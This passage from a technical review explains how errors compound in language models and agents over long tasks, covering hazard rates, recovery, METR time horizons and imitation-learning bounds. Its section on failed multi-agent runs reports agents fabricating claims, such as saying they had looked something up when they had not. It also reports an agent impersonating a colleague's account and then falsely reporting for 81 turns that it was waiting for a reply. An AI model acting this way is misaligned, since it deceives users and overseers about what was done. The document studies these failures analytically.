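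But this only slows the decay. If 9% of tokens are always key, a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them and is correct about 0.01% of the time. To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the text, and the error rate of the other tokens must shrink towards zero. A fixed share of 9% would violate the first condition. Arbuzov and colleagues expect both conditions to hold, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured the two error rates and the number of key tokens together on one benchmark.

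### Whether later tokens can undo an error

Of Miranda's three assumptions, the argument depends most on the one about recovery. Let $h_t$ be the hazard rate, the chance of an error at step $t$ given no error so far. By the chain rule, the probability of no error in $n$ steps is the product of the factors $1-h_t$, however the steps depend on one another. If the hazard rate never falls below some $\varepsilon > 0$, then

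$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)\;\le\;(1-\varepsilon)^n\;\le\;e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

So the chance of an error-free text falls at least exponentially even if errors are neither independent nor equally likely. To conclude that the final answer is wrong, one must also assume that no error is repaired.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a more general bound of this kind and states that assumption explicitly. Majumdar measures the distance between the model's output and a reference text, and assumes that extending the two texts never reduces it, so later tokens cannot undo an error. The measure can ignore harmless differences such as paraphrases. The assumption is reasonable if every token has to match the reference. It is wrong when only the final answer matters, because a reasoning model can write 17 × 6 = 92, check the result and correct it to 102.

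Majumdar also considers an ideal verifier that finds deviations and resets them. In the theorem, this verifier reduces the extra penalty from accumulated drift but leaves the factor $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ unchanged. The bound would not apply to a verifier that could repair every error, because that would violate the bound's assumption.

Miranda suggests replacing the no-recovery assumption with a process that has two states, on track and off track. Suppose a process on track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and a process off track recovers with probability 0.2. If $a_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ steps, then

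$$a_{t+1}=0.99\,a_t+0.2\,(1-a_t)$$

Starting from $a_0 = 1$, the probability of being on track settles at $0.2/(0.2+0.01)$, or about 95%, within 20 steps and stays there however long the process runs. Without recovery, the probability of still being on track after 1,000 steps is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004.

Over 1,000 steps, a run goes off track nine or ten times on average. Only about one run in 23,000 never does, yet about 95% of runs are on track at the end. LeCun's formula gives the probability that no error ever occurred, but someone who wants a correct program or sum needs the probability that the final result is right.

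For a safety property, such as never leaking a customer's data, the probability of making no errors is what matters. The exponential decay also returns, though more slowly, if a small share of errors are irreparable. If one in a hundred errors in the two-state example is irreparable, about 9% of runs will have hit such an error after 1,000 steps, and about 61% after 10,000.

How often models recover depends heavily on the information they get. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, number each record in a long list. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on either of two machines. Serval then changed one number in the model's own history to make it ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly but continued from the wrong number, so the count stayed wrong. When a reminder of the correct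 count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. In terms of the two-state model, the reminder raised the recovery rate from about zero to nearly one.

An agent's errors do not always determine whether it completes its task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Easier tasks may explain part of this gap, since they probably make both recovery and success more likely. Still, about a fifth of the runs without any recovery succeeded, so the errors in those runs did not prevent success. Two-fifths of the runs with full recovery failed.

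## How agents' success falls with task length, and where failed runs go wrong

A job that takes a programmer eight hours usually contains harder problems than one that takes ten minutes, whereas a running sum can get longer without getting harder in any other way. METR, a research non-profit, tests agents on real work of this sort and measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that a model completes half the time. They estimated it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

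### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays professionals to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. The suite that METR used until late 2026 has 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of them had no usable human times, so METR relied on an expert's value. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

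$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the human time and $p$ the probability of success. The 50% horizon is the $t$ at which $p$ is one half, or $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon only 15 minutes (Ord, 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*). On a curve through those two points, the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. They are about 4 to 1 at 15 minutes, 2 to 1 at half an hour, 1 to 1 at an hour and 1 to 2 at two hours.

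The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works or how many steps it takes. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks rather than a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

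In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The suite has few tasks that long, and the estimates of how long they take humans are more often guesses. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more at this range. METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

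The growth trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human task times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

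METR has since extended the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on tasks that a program can check, but did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

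### A constant hazard rate, and its correction

In May 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. This is the $(1-e)^n$ argument with minutes in place of tokens, and it gives a success rate of

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

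The formula also predicts the horizon at any success rate. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. The exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

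The human results did not fit this model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change with length:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

If $k=1$, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as $t$ grows, in proportion to $t^{k-1}$. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model. The following month Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was convinced because every model's $k$ was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The values of $k$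 clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans, and barely changed as models improved. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rates were lower at every length.

The value of $k$ makes a large difference far from the 50% horizon:

| | One-eighth of the 50% horizon | At the 50% horizon | Eight times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard ($k=1$) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
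| Typical AI agent ($k=0.6$) | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| Humans ($k=0.37$) | 73% | 50% | 22% |

The last figure agrees with the human results at 12 hours, which is eight times an hour and a half. For a given 50% horizon, a lower $k$ raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon but reduces it on shorter ones. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, its 99% horizon is 104 seconds under a constant hazard rate and only about six seconds with $k=0.6$.

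Neither estimate of the 99% horizon is secure. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the two differ greatly at the extremes, and Ord reports that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he acknowledges that the data do not show which curve is right. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, and measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

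In both curves, the hazard falls on long tasks. The logistic curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet implies a hazard of about 1.7% per minute for the shortest tasks and half that at 59 minutes.

### Why a falling hazard need not mean steadier agents

METR's data cannot show whether an agent becomes more reliable as it gets further into a task, because the points on the curve come from different tasks. The success rate at eight hours is for whole eight-hour tasks, and nobody measured how often agents failed in the eighth hour of a run after getting through the first seven.

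Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard fall even if it is constant within every run. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 0.1 per step and the other half 0.001. At the first step the average hazard is about 5%. After 50 steps, only 0.5% of the runs on hard tasks have survived, compared with 95% of the runs on easy ones. The hazard among the survivors is then

$$\frac{0.9^{50}\times 0.1+0.999^{50}\times 0.001}{0.9^{50}+0.999^{50}}\approx 0.0015$$

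or 0.15%. The pooled hazard has fallen by a factor of more than thirty, although no run became any safer. Ord had described this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper and pointed out that a constant hazard could still hold for each task, even if the combined data hid it. The same caution applies to the human curve, which also combines people of different ability.

In METR's tests, GPT-5's success varied widely among tasks of similar length. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded in six out of six runs on only about one task in 64. So a 50% success rate near the horizon mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and running it again would help only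 on the tasks with mixed results.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite a similar pattern from a customer-service test. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If it had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed about 2% of tasks in all eight.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A hazard rate calculated from METR's data would be close to zero between 2 and 30 minutes because success barely drops there, but this reflects the choice of tasks and does not show that agents become more reliable after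 two minutes. Outside that range, longer tasks may be harder per minute, which would raise the pooled hazard. The fitted $k$ combines all these effects with what happens during a run.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) isolated what happens inside a run by lengthening tasks while keeping their steps alike. The experiments used nine models, most of them older, and four synthetic tasks, such as applying a series of edits to a string. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step best described the decline in success. Yet the average accuracy of individual steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising chance of failure per step.

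The figures don't fully support this interpretation. Models rarely recovered after a first error, so later steps would score worse even if the chance of a first error stayed the same. The running-sum experiment is stronger evidence, because accuracy still fell when each turn was scored against the model's own previous total. There is therefore some evidence that errors become more likely within a run of similar steps, although the pooled hazard in METR's data falls.

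### Ten models on short and long tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks fell into four length bands, with 33 tasks for each combination of field and length. Each model attempted every task three times. The average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% at 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% at 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

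Models differed widely around these averages. DeepSeek V3 fell from 92.9% on the shortest tasks to 79.8% on the longest, while Mistral Nemo, a much smaller model, fell from 53.5% to 12.1% by the second-shortest length. The decline also varied by field. With partial credit for completed subtasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. Document tasks that took people longer therefore didn't give an agent many more chances to go wrong.

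The study also argues that errors within a run are correlated, so an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it. Part of its evidence is that success fell faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If tasks in the 30-minute to two-hour range have four times as many steps, independent errors would give a success rate of $0.758^4$, or 33%, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight did better than predicted at that length, including DeepSeek V3, which succeeded on 84.8% of tasks against a predicted 74%.

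At the same error rate per step, more runs are free of errors when the errors cluster in a few runs, so a fast decline in success would be weak evidence that errors are correlated. A simpler explanation for Qwen3 30B's result is that the long tasks are harder.

Khanal and colleagues also counted runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask. These rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. This is consistent with agents making early mistakes that they never correct, but the first subtask of a long task may also be harder.

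The researchers also tested a scratchpad whose notes the agents saw again at every turn. On the two longest groups of tasks, it helped none of the ten models and made six perform worse. The researchers attribute this to the steps and context that the notes used up.

### Where failed runs go wrong

Success rates do not show when a run went wrong or whether anyone could have noticed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It could have looked Alex up in the staff directory. Instead it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Renaming an account, sending a message and waiting are all ordinary actions, but this combination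 of them made the run fail.

To look for such patterns more systematically, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from two public collections. Several agents worked together in every run, mostly on research questions. Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form, which included where the fault entered, how it spread, whether anything in the record contradicted it and how the agents responded. Claude had to cite a specific place in the record for each step it named.

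The researchers had no second set of human annotations to compare with Claude's, but people had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs. Claude chose exactly that step in 40 runs and came within one step of it in 52, or 59%. Its choice was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. The decisive mistake is the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude was looking for the first fault that led to the failure. When Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the agents later acted on.

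In those 88 runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, the most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as falsely claiming to have looked something up. Another 11% began when an agent misread or ignored a result.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Since the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show whether successful runs contain less contradictory evidence or whether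 their agents use it better.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents tried again or changed their plan in 34, but no response removed the faulty state completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the problem returned in another form. Claude judged that going back to an earlier checkpoint would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the restored agent would have repeated it.

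The absence of successful repairs is partly due to the design. For each run, Claude recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which excludes any fault the agents had fully repaired. But in most of the 11 runs where the fault Claude recorded came later than the human-labelled one, the agents had fixed the labelled mistake and then failed because of a different one.

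The study also found failures that no agent caused. In 26 of the 58 runs from one part of the larger collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. The researchers found the crashes with a simple text search, so this result does not depend on Claude's annotations.

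### Recovery and long-run survival

Wang and colleagues use a small model to explain why early, uncorrected faults matter so much. A run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability $r$ or fails for good with probability $b$. If $c_t$ and $x_t$ are the probabilities of being clean and contaminated after $t$ steps, then

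$$c_{t+1}=(1-q)\,c_t+r\,x_t$$

$$x_{t+1}=q\,c_t+(1-r-b)\,x_t$$

and the probability that the run has not failed is $c_t+x_t$. This extends the earlier two-state model of runs that go off track and return.

For illustration, Wang and colleagues set $q=0.03$ and $b=0.05$. Without recovery ($r=0$), about 11% of runs survive 100 steps, and fewer than half of those are clean. If $r$ rises to 0.25, about 64% survive, and most are clean.

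Recovery has such a strong effect because it changes how often a fault is fatal. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the chance that it fails is

$$\frac{b}{b+r}$$

With $r=0$, this is 1, so every fault is eventually fatal. With $r=0.25$, it is $0.05/0.30$, or one in six. An agent that cannot recover would have to cut its fault rate $q$ from 3% to about 0.6% to be as likely to survive 100 steps as one with $r=0.25$.

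Recovery only delays failure, as with the irreparable errors in the two-state example, and about 1% of runs survive 1,000 steps. The chance of failure at the next step starts at zero, because a run must become contaminated before it can fail, and then rises to a constant level of just under 0.5%. Although this chance never falls within a run, pooling tasks with very different fault rates could still produce a falling curve like the one in METR's data.

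Measuring $q$, $r$ and $b$ for real agents is harder, because a sample of failed runs leaves out most of the runs that recovered. Comparing how agents do after a mistake with how they do otherwise can also mislead. Wang and colleagues cite the coding agent SWE-agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made the next one more likely to fail, or both may have failed because the task was hard. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that introduces the error deliberately, as the running-sum study did.

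## Learning to copy an expert one step at a time: text and robots

How an agent learned partly determines how likely it is to make a mistake and to recover from one. Language models and many robots first learn by imitation. Their developers collect recordings of an expert at work and adjust the model until it predicts the expert's next step well, as measured on the expert's own runs. Once the model acts alone, each step starts from wherever its own earlier steps led, and accurate single-step predictions no longer guarantee a good run.

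In imitation learning, the learner needs a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The simplest method, behavior cloning, treats this as an ordinary problem of predicting the expert's action from the state. Next-token training is a special case, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the next state is the prefix plus that token. The expert is whoever or whatever wrote the training text.

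### The cost of never getting back on track

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly behavior cloning can go wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability $e$ at each step while it is still in states the expert visits. A mistake may take it to a state that no demonstration covers, such as a car having two wheels off the road, where it has nothing to copy. In the worst case it gets every later step wrong too.

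The first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$ and spoils $H-t+1$ of the $H$ steps. If each spoiled step costs one unit, the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} e(1-e)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\approx\;\frac{eH^2}{2}$$

where the approximation holds as long as $eH$ is small. With $e = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the cost is about 5 units. If the learner repaired each mistake at once, it would lose only the mistaken steps themselves, or $eH = 0.1$ units. Doubling the length of the run doubles the cost with repair and quadruples it without. Ross and Bagnell's bound is usually written as the smaller of $H$ and $eH^2$, up to a constant factor, since a run cannot lose more than all its steps.

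Ross and Bagnell also gave an example that reaches the quadratic bound, but it assumes a learner that errs at random with probability $e$. Rajaraman and colleagues note that real behavior cloning copies the expert in that example perfectly after a single demonstration. They then construct harder problems where quadratic growth is unavoidable. With $N$ demonstrations and $S$ possible states, every algorithm falls short of the expert by at least about $SH^2/N$ on some problem, even if it can query the expert during training. This is because the learner has no information about what the expert would do in a state that never came up, or where each action leads from there.

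### Why next-token training can escape the bound

Language models are trained with the logarithmic loss. If the model gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next in the training text, the loss for that token is $\ln(1/p)$. By the chain rule, the losses for all the tokens in a text add up to $\ln(1/P)$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives the whole text. Minimizing the token-by-token loss therefore selects the model that makes the complete training texts most probable. The same holds for an agent's runs, because the probabilities of the environment's responses are the same for every policy and don't affect which one is selected.

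Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, used this fact to prove a guarantee for whole sequences. It uses the Hellinger distance $D$ between two distributions over texts:

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2$$

The squared distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no text in common. Let $\Pi$ be the class of candidate models, $|\Pi|$ their number, and $n$ the number of training texts. If the class contains the true source $P$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained model $\hat P$ satisfies

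$$D^2(\hat P,P)\;\le\;\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length $H$ does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate models, 10,000 training texts and $\delta = 0.01$, the squared distance is at most 0.0037 and $D$ is at most 0.061, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

For any quality score between 0 and 1 given to finished texts, the trained model's average score is at most $D$ below that of the true source, because $D$ is never smaller than the total variation distance. The score can be 1 for texts that have a certain property and 0 for the rest. In the example, the share of texts that compile, or contain a particular error, therefore differs by at most 0.061 between the model and its source.

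Foster and colleagues show why mistakes do not compound when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. They consider the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in a run. Both pass through the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. Ross and Bagnell count mistakes per step in the expert's states, then multiply by $H$ to account for the move to the learner's states. Foster and colleagues avoid this factor by counting whole runs that contain a disagreement. The disagreement probability is at most $4D^2$, and the learner loses at most that share of the largest reward possible in a run. If the reward per step is at most one unit, the bound on the loss is therefore proportional to $H$ instead of $H^2$.

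Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound still holds, because $|\Pi|$ can depend on $H$. Their policies may use an unrelated rule at each step, so the logarithm of the number of policies grows in proportion to $H$ and the quadratic dependence on $H$ returns. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so its policy class does not grow with length in this way.

The result is also compatible with LeCun's $(1-e)^n$. If the chance of any disagreement stays the same while the demonstrations get longer, the chance per step must fall. The error rate $e$ then depends on the length of the training sequences and is not a fixed property of the method. The result gives no guarantee for a model that writes far beyond that length.

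The guarantee describes how error scales but is a poor guide to its actual size. For a network with billions of weights, $\ln|\Pi|$ is in the billions, so the bound is uninformative unless there are even more training texts. Experts that act randomly, such as human writers, are also harder to copy. For them, the expected loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, although it still does not depend on $H$ when the total score lies between 0 and 1.

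Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks of the same architecture, so the class contained the expert. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1. As the horizon grew, the loss relative to the expert did not grow for a simulated walking figure and fell slightly for the Atari game Beamrider. It grew in a text task where the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert networks' weights, which were larger for longer strings. Longer bracket strings seem to need a more complex model, so the class had to grow with $H$ in this task.

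### When no candidate model matches the source

No language model represents the source of all internet text exactly, and a small model trained to copy a large one may be unable to match it. The learner can then at best find the closest member of its class. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much worse the trained model is than this best member, and write the guarantee as

$$D^2(\hat P,P)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{Q\in\Pi}D^2(Q,P)+\varepsilon(n)$$

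where $\varepsilon(n)$ vanishes as the training data grow and $C$ is the amplification factor. With ordinary next-token training, $C$ can be proportional to $H$ even with unlimited data. Suppose the best model has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the source, and texts have 1,000 tokens. A factor of 1,000 raises the squared distance to 0.1. Any quality score of the best model is within 0.01 of the source's, while the bound for the trained model is 0.32. If a candidate model gives probability zero to something that does occur, $C$ can even be infinite.

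*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A model generates strings of $H$ zeros and ones and has one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. In a rare context, which occurs with probability $1/H$, the true string is all ones, and the model predicts a one at each step with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Otherwise the true tokens are fair coin flips, and the model predicts a one at each step with probability $\sigma(\theta/\sqrt H)$.

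Take $H = 10{,}000$. With $\theta = 0$ the model is exactly right in the common context and wrong only in the rare one, so the squared distance is about 0.0002. But training compares logarithmic losses:

- In the rare context, raising $\theta$ to 1 lowers the loss by 0.38 per token, or 3,800 per string. Since this context comes up once in 10,000 strings, the average saving is 0.38.
- In the common context, the probability of a one rises from 0.5 to 0.5025. This adds only 0.0000125 per token, or 0.125 per string.

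Training therefore yields $\theta = 1$. Common strings then contain 25 extra 1s on average, which is half a standard deviation, and the squared distance rises to about 0.06, roughly 300 times that of the best model.

Early mistakes don't cause later ones in this example, because the tokens are independent once the context is fixed. The amplification comes from the loss function. A rare kind of text can add at most twice its probability to the squared Hellinger distance, but its logarithmic loss grows with its length, so a model can lower its overall loss by fitting the rare text better and everything else slightly worse.

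### How much of the amplification is avoidable

Rohatgi and colleagues show that an existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, can in principle keep $C$ constant at any sequence length. It compares candidate models in pairs by the ratio of the probabilities they give to whole sequences, and it limits how much any one sequence can count. But it must find the model that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large classes of models.

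Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that fits the model by adding up separate losses for each position can amplify error by a factor of order $H$. Their proof uses an artificial class with separate parameters at every position, where the best model's squared distance is only $2^{-H}$. That error is negligible even after multiplication by $H$, so the proof establishes the amplification factor but doesn't show that every such method does substantial harm. For the ordinary logarithmic loss, they give examples in which the harm is substantial.

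They also look for faster algorithms that are not tied to single tokens, using simplified language models with fixed features, where only the weights are learned. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the hardness of learning parities with noise, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep $C$ below every fixed power of $H$, though this does not rule out $\sqrt H$, for example. With only two tokens, learning the text in blocks of $K$ tokens reduces $C$ to about $H/K$, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$.

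In November 2026 Jiang and colleagues solved part of the remaining problem. For binary tokens and bounded weights and features, they give a polynomial-time algorithm with an amplification of order $\sqrt H$ or $d$, the number of weights, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt H$ is a factor of 100 instead of 10,000 for sequences of 10,000 tokens. The algorithm gives exceptional training sequences less weight, so a few of them cannot distort the model's fit to the rest. Because it weights whole sequences, the barrier for token-by-token losses does not apply.

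They also prove that $\sqrt H$ is the best possible growth in the worst case, assuming that fast randomized algorithms cannot solve all problems in the class NP. This lower bound covers only algorithms that must return a model from the given class. It is still open whether a fast algorithm could do better by returning some other kind of text generator. Neither result covers networks that learn their own features, as all current language models do. The practical lesson is limited to the loss function. Part of the error in long outputs may come from how training weighs rare texts, and more data of the same kind would not remove that part.

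### Why the guarantee fails for continuous actions

A language model can choose exactly the token the expert would choose, but a robot copying a steering angle of 12.3 degrees will almost always be off by some small amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the guarantee for text therefore doesn't carry over to continuous actions. A learner can get arbitrarily close to a smooth expert on average and still choose a different action every time. The Hellinger distance then stays at its maximum, because it counts only exact overlap. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but it replaces the learner's errors with rounding errors.

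What matters for a robot is therefore whether small errors shrink or grow. Control theorists describe this with incremental stability. Take two runs of the same system, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and inputs $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is incrementally stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ with

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\;\le\;C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

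If both runs receive the same inputs, the sum is zero and the states converge, wherever they started. Different inputs push the states apart, but the effect of each difference fades. In the system $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$, an initial gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.35 in ten steps if the inputs are identical. If the inputs differ by at most 0.01 at every step, two runs that start together never get more than 0.1 apart, since $0.9\times0.1+0.01=0.1$. This bound is an inductive invariant, like those used in proof checking, so it holds for any number of steps.

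Engineers use "open loop" for a system driven by inputs fixed in advance, and "closed loop" for the system together with a policy that reacts to its state. If the learner's closed loop is stable and its policy does not react too sharply, the error over a whole run is at most a constant times the training error. However, training on demonstrations from a stable expert does not guarantee that the learner's closed loop will be stable.

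### How a stable expert can have an unstable copy

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an imitator can fail even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert. Their main theorem covers imitators that are smooth and depend only on the current state, apart from random noise whose distribution is the same in every state. For some problems, the error of any such imitator over $H$ steps is at least of the order of $1.05^H$ times the smallest achievable training error, until the error reaches a ceiling set by the imitator's smoothness. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The bound holds however the learner uses the demonstrations.

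The proof pits two systems against each other that look identical in the demonstrations. With one choice of their constants, the state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and without any action the systems move as follows:

| | Next $x$ | Next $y$ | Expert's action on $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $1.5x+0.75y$ | $-0.75x$ | $-0.75y-1.5x$ |
| System B | $-0.875x+0.75y$ | $0$ | $-0.75y+0.875x$ |

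Both systems are stable without control input. In system A, $x$ would grow by itself, but it pushes $y$ in the opposite direction, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back. In the demonstrations for this part of the problem, $x$ is always 0, and the expert cancels the influence of $y$. The learner copies this, which in system A removes the link that kept $x$ from growing. The expert makes up for it with the term $-1.5x$, which the demonstrations don't reveal because $x$ is always 0.

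Suppose the learner responds to $x$ by adding $ax$. Then $x$ is multiplied at each step by $1.5+a$ in system A and by $a-0.875$ in system B. No value of $a$ makes both factors smaller than 1 in size. The best compromise, $a=-0.3125$, makes both about 1.19 in size, so a deviation grows about 5,400-fold in 50 steps. The first small deviation comes from another region of the state space, where the expert's action follows a curve that no finite number of demonstrations determines exactly.

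Doing nothing would have been safe in both systems but would not have matched the expert. In simulations of the full construction, ordinary behavior cloning's prediction error on held-out demonstrations kept falling during training while its error in actual runs rose. Random actions did better over long runs than every learned policy tested.

A less simple policy can avoid this problem in the example. If the learner alternates between $a=-1.5$ and $a=0.875$, one of the two reactions brings $x$ to zero within two steps, whichever system it faces. Simchowitz and colleagues describe policies that alternate this way, switch at random, or infer the system from the run so far. But they prove that if the system is unstable on its own, the state has enough dimensions, and the learner sees only the expert's runs, every policy has errors that grow like $2^H$ in the worst case.

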